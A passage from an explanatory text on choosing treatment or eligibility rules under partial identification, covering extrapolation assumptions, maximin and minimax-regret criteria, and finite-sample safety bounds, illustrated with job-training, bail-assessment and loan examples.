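| Success changes by at most 0.25 per point | 0.45 to 0.95 | −0.05 to 0.45 |
| At most 0.20 per point | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0 to 0.40 |
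| At most 0.05 per point | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| A straight line through scores 4 and 5 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

Economic theory sometimes implies the shape of the curve relating a policy to its outcome. Higbee (2023), in *Policy Learning with New Treatments*, considers prices for connecting rural Kenyan households to the electricity grid. An experiment tried prices of 0, 15, 25 and 35 thousand shillings, but the policy maker might prefer one in between. Suppose 40 per cent of households accept at 15, 20 per cent at 25 and 10 per cent at 35. If demand never rises with price, between 20 and 40 per cent would accept at 20. Higbee also assumes that demand is convex, which means that each further price rise of the same size loses no more customers than the one before. The demand curve must then lie on or below the straight line between its values at 15 and 25, so at most 30 per cent accept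 at 20. It must also lie on or above the line through its values at 25 and 35, extended back to 20, so at least 25 per cent accept.

#### Borrowing from a group with a different cutoff

An agency may also be able to learn from a neighbour with a lower cutoff. Suppose the next district serves everyone who scores 3 or more, and its success rates are 0.64 at score 3 and 0.66 at score 4. The agency's own rate at score 4 is 0.70, which is 0.04 higher. If that difference were the same at score 3, the agency's rate there would be 0.68. If the difference could change by up to 0.02 per point, the rate would be between 0.66 and 0.70, and the gain between 0.16 and 0.20.

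Zhang and colleagues use this approach for the Colombian loan programme, where departments (administrative regions) had different cutoffs. The departments can have different students and enrolment rates, as long as the differences between departments change slowly with the test score. The method can evaluate new cutoffs only between the lowest and highest existing ones. No department offered loans below the lowest cutoff, so there are no data on how students with those scores would do with a loan.

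### Effects that add up across features

Many rules use several features instead of one score. A Lipschitz restriction then requires a measure of distance between people, and with many features most people may be far from anyone who received the other action. Another option is to assume that the features contribute separately, so that having one changes the average outcome by the same amount whether or not a person has the others. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest that a Lipschitz restriction may be a much weaker assumption, although neither implies the other.

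Suppose an agency records whether applicants have work experience and a driving licence, and trains only those with both. Among the applicants it turns away, the success rate is 0.30 for those with neither, 0.40 for those with only experience and 0.45 for those with only a licence. If the contributions of experience and a licence add up, applicants with both would have a success rate of 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.55 without training. If their success rate with training is 0.60 and a place costs 0.10, the agency would gain 0.05 per person trained by ending the training.

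Additivity gives an exact answer here, but it does not help predict the results of extending training to anyone new. Everyone who received training had both features, so their success rate of 0.60 does not show how much either feature contributes when people are trained. The success rate with training for people who have only a licence could still be anything from 0 to 1.

Whether additivity helps therefore depends on how the old rule combined the features. One part of the Public Safety Assessment, the scoring system for arrestees in Wisconsin, adds up points and flags a raised risk of violent crime at 4 points or more. For each risk factor in this flag, some arrestees who have it are flagged and some are not, so additivity is enough to identify the effects of both decisions. Far fewer effects can be identified if pairs of factors can also interact. For example, a violent current offence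 together with three or more earlier violent convictions always triggers the flag, so no unflagged case has that pair. In the preprint of their study, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a model with such interactions identifies the results of both decisions for only 28 of 1,891 cases.

Assuming additivity also helps little with the assessment's other two risk scores, which have six levels each. The effects of every level can be identified only if all six appear in the records for every value of every risk factor, and some of these combinations are missing.

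### Restricting effects instead of outcomes

Because the Wisconsin trial withheld the assessment from the judge in randomly chosen cases, it revealed what happens without a recommendation, for every kind of arrestee. The analyst can therefore write the outcome under recommendation a as the outcome without any recommendation plus an effect:

m(a, x) = m(∅, x) + τ(a, x)

where ∅ stands for withholding the assessment. The trial identifies m(∅, x) for everyone, and it identifies τ(a, x) wherever a is the recommendation that the existing formula gives. The only unknown is the effect of the other recommendations. If a good outcome is worth the same under every action, the m(∅, x) part contributes equally to the value of every rule, so it drops out of the comparison.

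Limiting how much effects can change between scores, rather than how much outcomes can change, can give a narrower range of estimates because effects often vary less from person to person than outcomes do. Suppose caseworkers make the final decision and the agency's score only generates advice. Without advice, success rates are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 at scores 3, 4 and 5. Advice to serve raises the rate to 0.63 at score 4 and 0.72 at score 5. These two rates differ by 0.09, so a limit on outcomes must allow a change of at least 0.09 per point. A limit of 0.10 puts the success rate with advice at score 3 between 0.53 and 0.73. The effects of advice, 0.03 and 0.02, differ by only 0.01. Even a limit of 0.02 per point, twice that difference, puts the effect at score 3 between 0.01 and 0.05, and the success rate with advice between 0.51 and 0.55.

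The advantage is smaller when data are scarce, because an estimated effect is the difference between two estimates and so is noisier than either. With additive models for the violence flag, Ben-Michael and colleagues found more statistical uncertainty about effects than about outcomes, even though additivity is a weaker assumption for effects. The approach also relies on effects being simpler than outcomes in the part of the population where nobody has observed the effects.

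### Testing and choosing the restrictions

An agency can check these restrictions only where it has data. Success differs by 0.02 between scores 4 and 5, so any limit below 0.02 per point must be wrong. But the decision depends on how success changes from score 4 to score 3, and the agency has never served anyone at score 3. Success could fall steeply just below the cutoff, and the records would not show it.

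Even with data, a small sample may not show that a limit is too strict. Khan and colleagues tested this by turning a biological dataset into artificial policy records and checking whether a fitted model stayed within various limits. A limit of 2 passed in 99.5 per cent of samples with 5,000 records, but in only 10.6 per cent of samples with 10,000. Limits of 3 or more always passed. On this dataset, though, a limit of 5 was already too loose for two cases to restrict each other if they differed by 0.2 on one feature, on a scale from 0 to 1.

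Additivity has the same problem. The supplemental appendix tests whether risk factors interact in their effect on violent crime, using only the interactions that the data can identify. It finds no evidence of interactions among unflagged arrestees (p = 0.75) but some evidence among flagged ones (p = 0.067). The test leaves out the combinations that never occur under the existing rule, which are the ones where additivity must be assumed because there are no data.

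Choosing a limit therefore requires some knowledge of the subject, though data can help set the scale. For the violence flag, Ben-Michael and colleagues take the largest difference between estimated effects at neighbouring point totals, multiply it by a constant C, and repeat the analysis for values of C from 1 to 10. The largest difference is 0.016 for not flagging someone and 0.433 for flagging them. The second figure is larger because the estimate jumps between 5 and 6 points, and very few arrestees have 6. At C = 3, the limit for flagging is 1.3 per point, which allows any effect in the possible range of −1 to 1.

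Zhang and colleagues have to set more limits, 506 for 23 departments, because each pair of departments needs one limit with a loan and one without. They estimate how fast each difference between departments is changing at the edge of the region where both can be observed, then multiply each estimate by the same factor M, between 0 and 4. At M = 0 the differences stay constant, and larger values allow them to change faster. They only have to choose M instead of 506 separate limits, but this assumes that the estimates have the right relative sizes.

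Neither procedure justifies treating the limit as known. Zhang and colleagues point out that their guarantees hold for limits fixed in advance and do not account for choosing the scale from the same data. An agency that tries several limits and adopts the one that permits its preferred change has no guarantee.

Reporting the limit at which the decision changes is more informative. In the score example, that limit is 0.20 per point. Success with training falls by 2 percentage points from score 5 to score 4. The agency can then ask people who know the applicants whether success could plausibly fall by more than 20 percentage points from score 4 to score 3.

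## Which worst case should the choice guard against?

Suppose the caseworkers cannot rule out that success with training falls by 25 percentage points from score 4 to score 3. The gain from serving applicants who score 3 then lies between −0.05 and 0.45 per person affected, so the agency has to choose a rule without knowing whether serving them would help. It can guard against the worst case, but which case is worst depends on whether it measures a rule's value, its gain over the status quo, or its regret against the oracle.

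### Three criteria

The difference is clearest when the old rule's results are uncertain too. Suppose an agency can train jobseekers for free, but must set its rule for a group of them before it knows whether the coming year will bring a recession or a boom. Under the old rule, which provides no training, 20 per cent would find work in a recession and 60 per cent in a boom. With training, 30 per cent would find work in a recession but only 40 per cent in a boom, because they would be in class while employers were hiring. The agency could also train a third of the group, chosen by lottery.

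| Rule | Value in a recession | Value in a boom | Lowest value | Lowest gain | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train nobody (status quo) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Train a third | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.23 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Train everyone | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

Under maximin welfare, the agency chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value, which here is training everyone. Under maximin gain, it trains nobody, because any training could leave the group worse off than the status quo. Under minimax regret, it trains a third of the group, because every other share has a higher worst-case regret.

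The main argument for maximin welfare, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, is that it needs no probabilities. The agency does not have to judge how likely a recession is, and at least 30 per cent will find work whether or not one occurs. The usual alternative is to assign a prior probability to each possible state of the world and maximise the expected value. Higbee points out that under partial identification the prior still has a substantial influence in large samples, because the data cannot correct it where they are uninformative.

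Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the criterion a formal basis in 1989. As Ben-Michael and colleagues summarise it, maximising worst-case expected utility is equivalent to having preferences that satisfy some standard conditions and show an aversion to uncertainty. Roughly, if someone with this aversion is indifferent between two gambles, they like a mixture of the two at least as much as either one, because the mixture is a hedge. People often disagree about which possibilities the worst case should range over, and the theorem does not settle that.

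The table also shows the weakness of maximin welfare. Every rule has its lowest value in a recession, so the agency ignores the boom, even though training everyone would then put 20 per cent of the group out of work. Leonard Savage criticised this kind of pessimism in 1951.

Maximin gain compares each new rule with the one already in force. Ben-Michael and colleagues consider it natural to require that a new rule perform at least as well. Anything that hurts both rules equally, as a recession might, also cancels out of the comparison. If the agency knows the status quo's value, as in the score example, maximin gain and maximin welfare pick the same policy, because subtracting a known constant from every policy's value does not change the policies' order.

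Manski defends minimax regret by criticising hypothesis tests. In a conventional medical trial, doctors keep the standard treatment unless the new one is significantly better. The test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly favouring a new treatment that is no better, and typically a 10 to 20 per cent chance of missing a real improvement. Manski sees no reason why a clinician who cares about patients should tolerate the second error so much more than the first. Tests also account for how likely an error is, but not how serious it is. Regret depends on both, and it counts a missed improvement as heavily as a harm of the same size.

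Jörg Stoye added evidence that minimax regret leads to sensible decisions in standard problems. Opocher reports that in a randomised trial with two groups of equal size and outcomes of success or failure, minimax regret means choosing the treatment with the higher success rate in the sample, or tossing a coin if the rates are equal.

### Why maximin gain never makes things worse

With unlimited data, maximin gain comes with a guarantee that Ben-Michael and colleagues call population safety. It needs two conditions: the policy class includes the status quo π₀, and the true outcome function m* belongs to the restricted model class M, the set of functions that fit both the data and the assumptions. Write the worst-case gain of a policy as

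G(π) = min over m in M of [ V(π, m) − V(π₀, m) ]

and let π̂ be a policy in the class with the largest G. The proof takes three steps:

1. The status quo's gain over itself is zero under every function in M, so G(π₀) = 0.
2. Since π₀ is in the policy class and π̂ has the largest worst-case gain in that class, G(π̂) ≥ G(π₀) = 0.
3. Since m* is in M, the true gain V(π̂, m*) − V(π₀, m*) cannot be lower than the worst case G(π̂), so it is at least zero.

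The argument works for any policy class that contains the status quo and any set M that contains the truth, however complicated. The agency does not need to know the status quo's value. In the recession example, maximin gain is safe even though the old rule might put anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent of the group in work.

The guarantee fails without the second condition. Suppose the agency assumes that the success rate changes by at most 0.05 per point of score, and concludes that serving applicants who score 3 gains at least 0.15 per person. If their true success rate with training is 0.30, the agency loses 0.20 per person. The first condition fails if, for example, a new law forbids the old rule. The agency must then choose among the remaining rules, all of which may be worse than the old one.

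With a finite sample the agency does not know M exactly, so the guarantee becomes a matter of probability.

### The share that minimises the worst regret

Suppose the agency knows only that the gain from serving a group lies between −L and U, where L and U are both positive, and that it can serve a share p of the group by lottery. If the true gain is positive, the oracle serves everyone. The agency's regret is then the gain it forgoes on the people it turns away, which is at most (1 − p)U. If the true gain is negative, the oracle serves nobody, and the agency's regret is the harm to the people it serves, at most pL. Raising p lowers the possible forgone gain and raises the possible harm, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

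(1 − p)U = pL, which gives p = U / (U + L)

The worst-case regret at this share is UL / (U + L). In the score example, L is 0.05 and U is 0.45, so the agency serves 90 per cent of the applicants who score 3. If training helps as much as possible, the agency forgoes 0.45 on a tenth of the group, an average of 0.045 per person in the group. If training harms as much as possible, the agency loses 0.05 on nine-tenths of the group, also an average of 0.045. Under maximin gain, the agency would serve nobody new.

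The table applies the formula to the ranges from earlier assumptions about serving score 3. Under maximin gain, the agency would serve nobody new in any of the four rows.

| Assumption | Gain per person affected | Share served under minimax regret | Largest possible loss per person affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates lie between 0 and 1 | −0.50 to 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Success does not fall as the score rises | −0.50 to 0.20 | 29% | 0.14 |
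| Training does not reduce success | −0.10 to 0.50 | 83% | 0.08 |
| Success changes by at most 0.25 per point | −0.05 to 0.45 | 90% | 0.045 |

In the first row the agency knows nothing about how these applicants would do with training, yet it trains half of them and might lose 0.25 per person affected. Higbee also observes that minimax regret recommends new treatments more often than a comparison with the baseline would. In the study of Kenyan electricity connections, the minimax-regret policy offers more than 97 per cent of the population a price not tested in the experiment. Under maximin welfare, an untested price would have to beat the tested ones in every possible state.

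Minimax regret therefore limits harm but does not rule it out. Harm cannot exceed regret, so the agency in the score example can lose at most 0.045 per person affected. But if a loss of L is possible, serving a share p of the group risks a loss of pL, which is zero only when p = 0. An agency that wants to guarantee no harm has to compare each rule with the status quo, as maximin gain does.

An agency can also compromise between the two criteria by giving harm more weight than forgone gains. Opocher describes a version by Aleksey Tetenov in which the planner multiplies the regret from harmful changes by a number K. Here, the share served becomes U / (U + KL). Tetenov showed that, for normally distributed estimates, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level amounts to setting K at about 102, and a test at the 1 per cent level to about 970. With K = 102, the agency would serve 8 per cent of the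 applicants who score 3 and could lose at most 0.004 per person affected. As K grows without limit, the share falls to zero, which is the choice under maximin gain.

#### If a lottery is not possible

Opocher finds it hard to imagine a policymaker who assigns a programme to a whole population at random. People with the same score would receive different treatment, which the law may not allow. But random assignment would supply the missing data about score 3.

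Without a lottery, the minimax-regret rule is to serve the whole group if U is larger than L and nobody otherwise, so the agency decides by the midpoint of the range. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* derives a similar rule for outcomes that have an order but no natural scale, such as stages of recovery. In the score example the midpoint is 0.20, so the agency serves everyone who scores 3. The agency's largest possible loss then rises from 0.045 to 0.05.

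### No criterion is best in every sense

Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, discusses these criteria alongside several others. An optimist might choose the policy with the highest best-case value. The Hurwicz criterion compromises by giving the best case a weight α and the worst case a weight 1 − α. In the score example, the agency would serve the new group under this criterion if 0.45α exceeds 0.05(1 − α), that is, for any α above 0.1. So even a fairly pessimistic agency would serve applicants it would turn away under maximin gain.

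All these criteria lead to the same decision when the range for the effect excludes zero, but when it includes zero, a policy that is optimal under one can be suboptimal under another. Cui concludes that under partial identification, a policy can be optimal only relative to a chosen criterion.

The criteria can give different recommendations for most of a population. Cui reanalyses data on 3,010 young American men to see who would earn more by continuing their education after high school. The bounds establish a benefit for only 323 of them. For one of the others, the optimist's criterion recommends more education, while maximin welfare and minimax regret without a lottery recommend against it. Cui suggests asking people about their attitude to risk and choosing the criterion to match. That could work for a patient choosing a treatment, but a court or a welfare office has to apply one rule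 to everybody.

Minimax regret without a lottery can also lead to opposite decisions for groups that barely differ. Cui constructs an example with two equally large groups in which treatment raises the success rate by 0.20 in both. Because unrecorded factors may have influenced who received the treatment, the analyst can only bound its effect, between −0.293 and 0.307 for the first group and between −0.302 and 0.298 for the second. The midpoint is just above zero for the first group and just below for the second, so the analyst treats only the first, although treatment would have helped both. An analyst who pooled the groups would have treated both. With a lottery, the analyst would treat 51 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second.

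### What changes when the estimates are noisy

So far the agency has known the range exactly. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025) study the choice between a status quo and a new policy when sampling error adds to the uncertainty. In this setting, a decision rule sets in advance the share of the population to treat for each estimate the data might produce.

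In one of their examples, a country considers adopting a policy that other countries have tried. The effect may differ between countries by at most 2.5 for each unit of difference in a background characteristic. The most similar country with a trial is 7.5 units away, so the effect at home can differ from the effect there by up to 2.5 × 7.5 = 18.75. If the trial's estimate is 10, the effect at home could be anywhere from −8.75 to 28.75, before allowing for sampling error (the trial's standard error is 3.9).

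#### Every rule is admissible

Statisticians often begin by discarding inadmissible rules. A rule is inadmissible if some other rule does at least as well in every possible state and better in at least one. When the data identify the effect, this step eliminates many rules. With a single normally distributed estimate, for example, it leaves only rules that adopt the policy when the estimate exceeds some threshold. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when the data only partially identify the effect, this step eliminates no rules, not even one that adopts the policy only when the estimate is negative.

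To see why, suppose that rule B does at least as well as rule A in every state, and that the true effect in the neighbouring country is 5, so the effect at home could be positive or negative. If B treats a larger share than A on average over samples, it does worse when the effect at home is negative. If it treats a smaller share, it does worse when the effect is positive. B must therefore treat the same average share as A. The same holds for every true effect in the neighbouring country for which the effect at home could have either sign. With normally distributed estimates, two rules can have the same average share across an interval of true effects only if they are practically identical, so B cannot do better than A in any state.

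The proof depends on the distribution of the sampling error. If the error could never exceed a known limit, some estimates would be possible only if the effect at home were positive, and a rule that ignored the data and tossed a coin would be inadmissible.

#### Maximin welfare and the data

Under maximin welfare, the best choice is to keep the status quo regardless of the data, so the criterion is not useful here. If the status quo has a value of zero, any rule that sometimes adopts the new policy has a negative expected value in some state, because even a harmful policy occasionally produces a favourable estimate. A rule that never adopts the policy has a worst-case value of zero, which no other rule can exceed.

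Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the status quo has the same worst-case value over the states where the new policy is no better as it has over all states. The recession example does not meet this condition. The status quo has its lowest value in a recession, which is when training helps, and maximin welfare leads to training everyone. If both policies could turn out arbitrarily badly, every rule typically has the same worst case, so maximin welfare cannot rank the rules.

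This result does not apply to cautious methods that learn from data, including the one Ben-Michael and colleagues use, because they take the worst case at a different stage. Under maximin welfare in Wald's sense, the country takes the worst case over every state that was possible before it saw any data. Ben-Michael and colleagues first use the data to build a confidence set, which leaves out functions that fit the records badly, and then take the worst case over the remaining functions. A better estimate moves the confidence set, so the decision can change. Opocher describes a general version of this approach by Isaiah Andrews and Jiafeng Chen.

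In the example, the country could subtract 1.645 × 3.9 ≈ 6.4 from the estimate for sampling error and 18.75 for the difference between countries, and adopt the policy if the result is positive. It would keep the status quo at an estimate of 10 and adopt the policy at any estimate above 25.2. With this rule, the country accepts a risk of up to 5 per cent of adopting a harmful policy. That risk is acceptable under a safety guarantee but counts against the rule under Wald's criterion, however small it is.

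Minimax regret can also lead an agency to ignore its data. Opocher describes a result by Stoye for a continuous score when nothing limits how much the effects can differ between applicants with almost identical scores. If the results of both actions are unknown, the minimax regret rule treats half the applicants at every score, whatever the data show.

#### Many rules with the same worst regret

In the country's problem, minimax regret does make use of the estimate, but it does not single out one rule. Let k be the largest possible difference between the two effects, here 18.75, let σ be the standard error, and let Y be the estimate. If k is more than about 1.25σ (the exact factor is √(π/2)), one rule with the smallest worst-case regret treats the share

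(Y + ρ*) / (2ρ*) for estimates between −ρ* and ρ*

It treats nobody below this interval and everybody above it. The number ρ* is the positive solution of

ρ* = k [ 1 − 2Φ(−ρ*/σ) ]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The equation printed beside the rule in the article lacks the minus sign inside Φ. Its right-hand side would then be negative for every positive ρ*, so it would have no positive solution. The article's appendix has the correct sign.

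With k = 18.75 and σ = 3.9, ρ* is almost exactly 18.75. If the estimate is 10, the country therefore treats 28.75/37.5, or about 77 per cent, of its population. This is the share U / (U + L) for the estimated range of −8.75 to 28.75.

Stoye had earlier found a second rule, which treats the share Φ(Y/σ̃), where σ̃ = √(2k²/π − σ²) ≈ 14.4. At an estimate of 10, it treats about 76 per cent. The two rules differ more at higher estimates. At 20, the estimated range runs from 1.25 to 38.75, which excludes harm, so the piecewise-linear rule treats everyone, while Stoye's treats 92 per cent.

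Both rules have a worst-case regret of k/2, about 9.4, and so does any weighted average of them, so there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the piecewise-linear one because, within a broad class of such rules, it uses a lottery for the narrowest range of estimates. Both rules rely entirely on the nearest country, although a second trial, 7.9 units away, has a smaller standard error of 2.4.

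If the range is wide enough compared with the sampling error, every minimax-regret rule that treats more people as the estimate rises uses a lottery for some estimates. The theorem covers rules that depend on the data only through a particular weighted combination of the estimates, which in this example is the nearest country's estimate alone. It also assumes that the set of possible states is convex and symmetric around zero, as it is here. Other rules could imitate a lottery by using irrelevant details of the data, but they would switch back and forth between adopting and rejecting the policy as the estimate rose.

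The lottery lowers the country's worst-case expected regret. Suppose the country instead adopts the policy whenever the estimate is positive, and the true effect in the neighbouring country is −4. The estimate is then negative in about 85 per cent of samples, so the country usually rejects the policy, although the effect at home could be as high as 14.75. Its expected regret could reach 12.5, compared with at most 9.4 under the lottery.

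The next table compares the rules. Harm and regret are averages over samples in the worst possible state, and all the rules use only the nearest country's estimate.

| Rule | Share treated at an estimate of 10 | Worst expected harm | Worst expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0% | 0 | No limit |
| Adopt if the estimate exceeds 25.2 | 0% | 0.03 | 36 |
| Adopt if the estimate is positive | 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
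| Minimax regret, piecewise-linear | 77% | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Minimax regret, Stoye's rule | 76% | 9.4 | 9.4 |

The cautious rule based on a confidence bound has an expected harm close to zero, but its regret can be almost four times that of the minimax-regret rules. At an estimate of 10, the minimax-regret rules expose about three-quarters of the population to a policy whose worst-case effect is −8.75, so the worst-case loss averages about 6.7 per person. They treat about a quarter of the population even at an estimate of −10, when the evidence points towards harm, which a government that has promised not to make things worse could hardly defend.

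#### When hedging becomes unnecessary

If the data are imprecise enough that k is at most 1.25σ, minimax regret means adopting the policy outright or rejecting it, with no lottery. In the simplest case, with evidence from one country, the decision depends only on the sign of the estimate. Sampling error already makes that decision unpredictable enough that a lottery would add nothing. For the country in the example, the standard error would have to be at least about 15, instead of 3.9, for the lottery to disappear.

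These results assume that the estimates are exactly normally distributed with a known standard error. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, show that suitable versions of the rules remain approximately optimal in large samples when identification and sampling error matter about equally.

One of their applications suggests that wide ranges are common. In a trial with missing outcomes, k is the average of the two groups' missing shares. If 10 per cent of the outcomes are missing in each group, k is 0.10. Minimax regret then calls for a lottery at some estimates once the standard error falls below 0.08. With success rates near one half, only about 70 people per group are needed to reach that standard error.

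If there is so much data that sampling error hardly matters, Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend putting the estimated bounds into the formula for a known range. For the training agency, that again means serving 90 per cent of the applicants who score 3.

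## How strong is the guarantee in a finite sample?

With unlimited data, maximin gain cannot do worse than the status quo if the agency's assumptions are true. But a real agency has limited records, and the success rates it extrapolates from may be high by chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues allow for this by enlarging the set of outcome functions they treat as possible. They then prove an upper limit on the probability that the chosen rule does worse than the status quo by more than a specified amount.

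### From the records to a new rule

Suppose the training agency has 250 records at each of the five scores. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a confidence band around the average recorded outcome at each score, wide enough to contain all the true averages at once with probability at least 1 − α. With an error rate of 1 per cent at each score, the band is at most ±0.08 wide and α is 0.05.
2. Collect every function in the outcome model class F that stays inside the band wherever the agency has data. This gives an enlarged model class, M̂. Whenever the band is right, M̂ contains every function in M, the class the agency would have with unlimited data.
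3. For each candidate rule, find the smallest gain over the status quo that any function in M̂ implies.
4. Adopt the rule whose smallest gain is largest.

In symbols, the chosen rule is

π̂ = the π in the policy class that maximises min over m in M̂ of [ V̂(π, m) − V̂(π₀) ]

where V̂ is the average over the records instead of the population. Ben-Michael and colleagues call π̂ the empirical safe policy.

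The band must hold at all scores at once because the lower bound for an untried case is the highest of several figures, one from each observed score. If chance error inflates even one of these figures, the bound may be too high.

At score 4, the lower end of the band is 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62. If success with training can change by at most λ per point, the rate at score 3 is at least 0.62 − λ. The smallest gain from serving an applicant with that score is therefore

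(0.62 − λ) − 0.10 − 0.40 = 0.12 − λ

With unlimited data, serving score 3 was safe for any λ up to 0.20 per point. With 250 records at each score, the limit drops to 0.12, so an agency that thinks the rate could change by 0.15 per point would now keep its cutoff.

The 0.40 in this calculation is the recorded success rate of applicants who scored 3 and received no training. This rate also comes from a sample, but the procedure doesn't account for its sampling error. The safety theorem covers that error separately.

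### The safety theorem

The theorem makes two assumptions: the policy class Π includes the status quo, and the true outcome function belongs to M. Then, for any δ between 0 and 1/e (about 0.37), with probability at least 1 − α − δ,

V(π₀) − V(π̂) ≤ 6C(K − 1) [ maxₐ Rₙ(Πₐ) + 2√( log((K − 1)/δ) / n ) ]

Here n is the number of records, K is the number of actions and C is the largest absolute value of the utility. The right-hand side is the slack, the loss that the theorem does not rule out.

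Rₙ(Πₐ) is the Rademacher complexity of the policy class, which measures how easily the class can fit noise. Πₐ is the set of yes-or-no functions that show, for each rule in the class, who would receive action a. For any such set G,

Rₙ(G) = E[ max over g in G of | (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ g(Xᵢ) | ]

where each εᵢ is a fair coin toss worth +1 or −1. Imagine attaching a toss to every record and looking for the rule whose decisions match the tosses best. If the class contains only the rule that serves everyone, the match is just the average toss, which is close to zero in a large sample. If it contains every conceivable rule and no two applicants are alike, one rule serves exactly the applicants with +1, and the complexity stays near one half however many records there are. The slack would then never fall below 3C.

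The theorem needs this measure because the agency chooses its rule using the same records. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the simpler analysis, which assumes a function fixed in advance, does not apply in that case.

The proof splits the loss into three parts:

V(π₀) − V(π̂) = [ V(π₀) − V̂(π₀) ] + [ V̂(π₀) − V̂(π̂) ] + [ V̂(π̂) − V(π̂) ]

In this equation, V̂ uses the true outcome function wherever a rule departs from the status quo.

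1. The middle part cannot be positive if M̂ contains the truth. As with unlimited data, the smallest gain of π̂ is at least zero, because the agency could have kept the status quo. Its sample gain under the true function is at least as large.
2. The first and last parts are differences between a sample average and a population average. Neither can exceed the largest such difference for any rule in the class. A standard result limits that difference, with probability at least 1 − δ, by the complexity of the class and a term for sampling variation.
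3. The band fails with probability at most α and the second step with probability at most δ, so both hold with probability at least 1 − α − δ.

α is only the risk that the band misses the true averages. Reducing α widens the band and makes rule changes rarer, but does not reduce the slack. If the band is so wide that an agency never changes its rule, the agency has no risk of doing worse than the status quo, yet the theorem gives it the same slack as any other agency.

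The supplemental appendix also covers an agency that uses no band and extrapolates directly from the estimates. The loss the theorem allows then includes an extra term, 2C times the largest error in any estimated lower bound. If the success rate at score 4 is estimated at 0.70 but is really 0.62, the lower bound at score 3 is 0.08 too high, which adds 0.16 to the allowed loss. With a band, the agency instead accepts a small probability that the guarantee fails.

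### Putting numbers into the theorem

Take two actions, eight candidate cutoffs, δ = 0.05 and 1,891 records, the number of cases in the Wisconsin bail trial. For N yes-or-no functions, the complexity is at most √(2 log N / n), a result known as Massart's finite lemma, which the lecture notes *Chapter 8 Vapnik-Chervonekis (VC) Theory* explain. Eight cutoffs count as N = 16, because the absolute value in the definition also rewards a rule for matching the opposite of every toss. The slack is then

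6C × [ √(2 log 16 / 1,891) + 2√(log 20 / 1,891) ] ≈ 6C × (0.054 + 0.080) ≈ 0.80C

For the training agency, C is 1, so the theorem allows a loss of 0.80 per applicant. This bound is too loose to help the agency decide whether to serve applicants who score 3. They are a fifth of all applicants, so even if training never worked, serving them would add a loss of at most 0.10 per applicant overall. The allowed loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing it to 0.05 takes about 487,000 records.

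The search over eight rules accounts for 0.32 of the slack, so searching fewer rules would not reduce it much. More actions make the slack far larger. With six actions and the same complexity, it would be about 4.6C.

The proof also seems to drop a factor of two in the step after it bounds the error by twice the complexity of a related class. Restoring that factor raises the slack to about 1.13C.

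#### A tighter calculation for a short list

For a list this short, the agency can get a much smaller figure by applying Hoeffding's inequality to each rule. Moving a cutoff either serves more people or serves fewer. With the agency's utilities, each record's contribution to the gain from such a move lies in an interval of length 2. For one rule fixed in advance, the chance that the average contribution exceeds its expected value by more than t is at most exp(−nt²/2). Seven of the eight rules differ from the status quo, so the agency sets

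7 × exp(−nt²/2) = 0.05

and finds that t is about 0.07. This can replace the theorem's slack, because the rest of the proof only needs the chosen rule's sample gain not to overstate its true gain by more than t.

| Calculation for the training agency | Possible loss with 1,891 records | Records needed for 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem as published | 0.80 | 487,000 |
| Theorem with the factor of two restored | 1.13 | 960,000 |
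| Hoeffding's inequality for each rule | 0.07 | 4,000 |

Most of the half-million records are therefore a consequence of the theorem's generality, not of the agency's problem.

The agency can remove the slack when it considers a single score. In the example with 250 records per score, the band for untrained applicants who scored 3 runs up to 0.48. If the agency uses 0.48 instead of 0.40, the smallest gain is 0.04 − λ. If the band and the limit are right, serving score 3 causes no loss on average. But the agency can now lower its cutoff only if it believes that success changes by at most 0.04 per point, instead of 0.12.

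### What is a loose guarantee worth?

Theorists rarely expect bounds like this to be tight. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Active Learning* (2022) notes that in practice people use them as a sign that a learning method is sound, rather than to judge how far to trust a particular model. One reason is that the bounds often contain constants that are hard to know.

A bound can also be useful for comparisons when its numerical value is uninformative. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that even small multiplicative factors can make a bound vacuous, and suggests asking whether it at least rises and falls with the true error. The safety theorem does reasonably well by that standard, since it correctly implies that more records reduce the risk of overfitting and that larger policy classes increase it. This supports Ben-Michael and colleagues' advice to look for limited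 adjustments to an existing rule rather than redesign it completely.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, for models with very many parameters, certain types of bound cannot be tight for every population without further assumptions. Researchers disagree about how far this applies to existing bounds for neural networks. Choosing from a list of eight cutoffs is a much simpler problem, so the result does not justify a slack of 0.80.

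Tightness also determines whether an institution can use a guarantee. *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (2022) tests several bounds on records from policies that chose actions at random. The paper's tighter bounds certified an improvement over the policy that had produced the data in most scenarios, while an earlier bound did so in none.

Samples of this size can support useful guarantees when the data cover both actions. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives a limit on the expected regret of choosing whichever treatment did better in a trial. With two groups of 945 people each, about the same total as in Wisconsin, the limit is 0.014 of the range of outcomes. This problem is easier, with only two options and no extrapolation. The limit also applies to the average over possible samples. Simple limits can be too pessimistic. *Probabilistic Prediction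 for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) derives one from Hoeffding's inequality for a related problem, finds that the exact worst-case regret is sometimes much lower, and recommends computing the exact value numerically.

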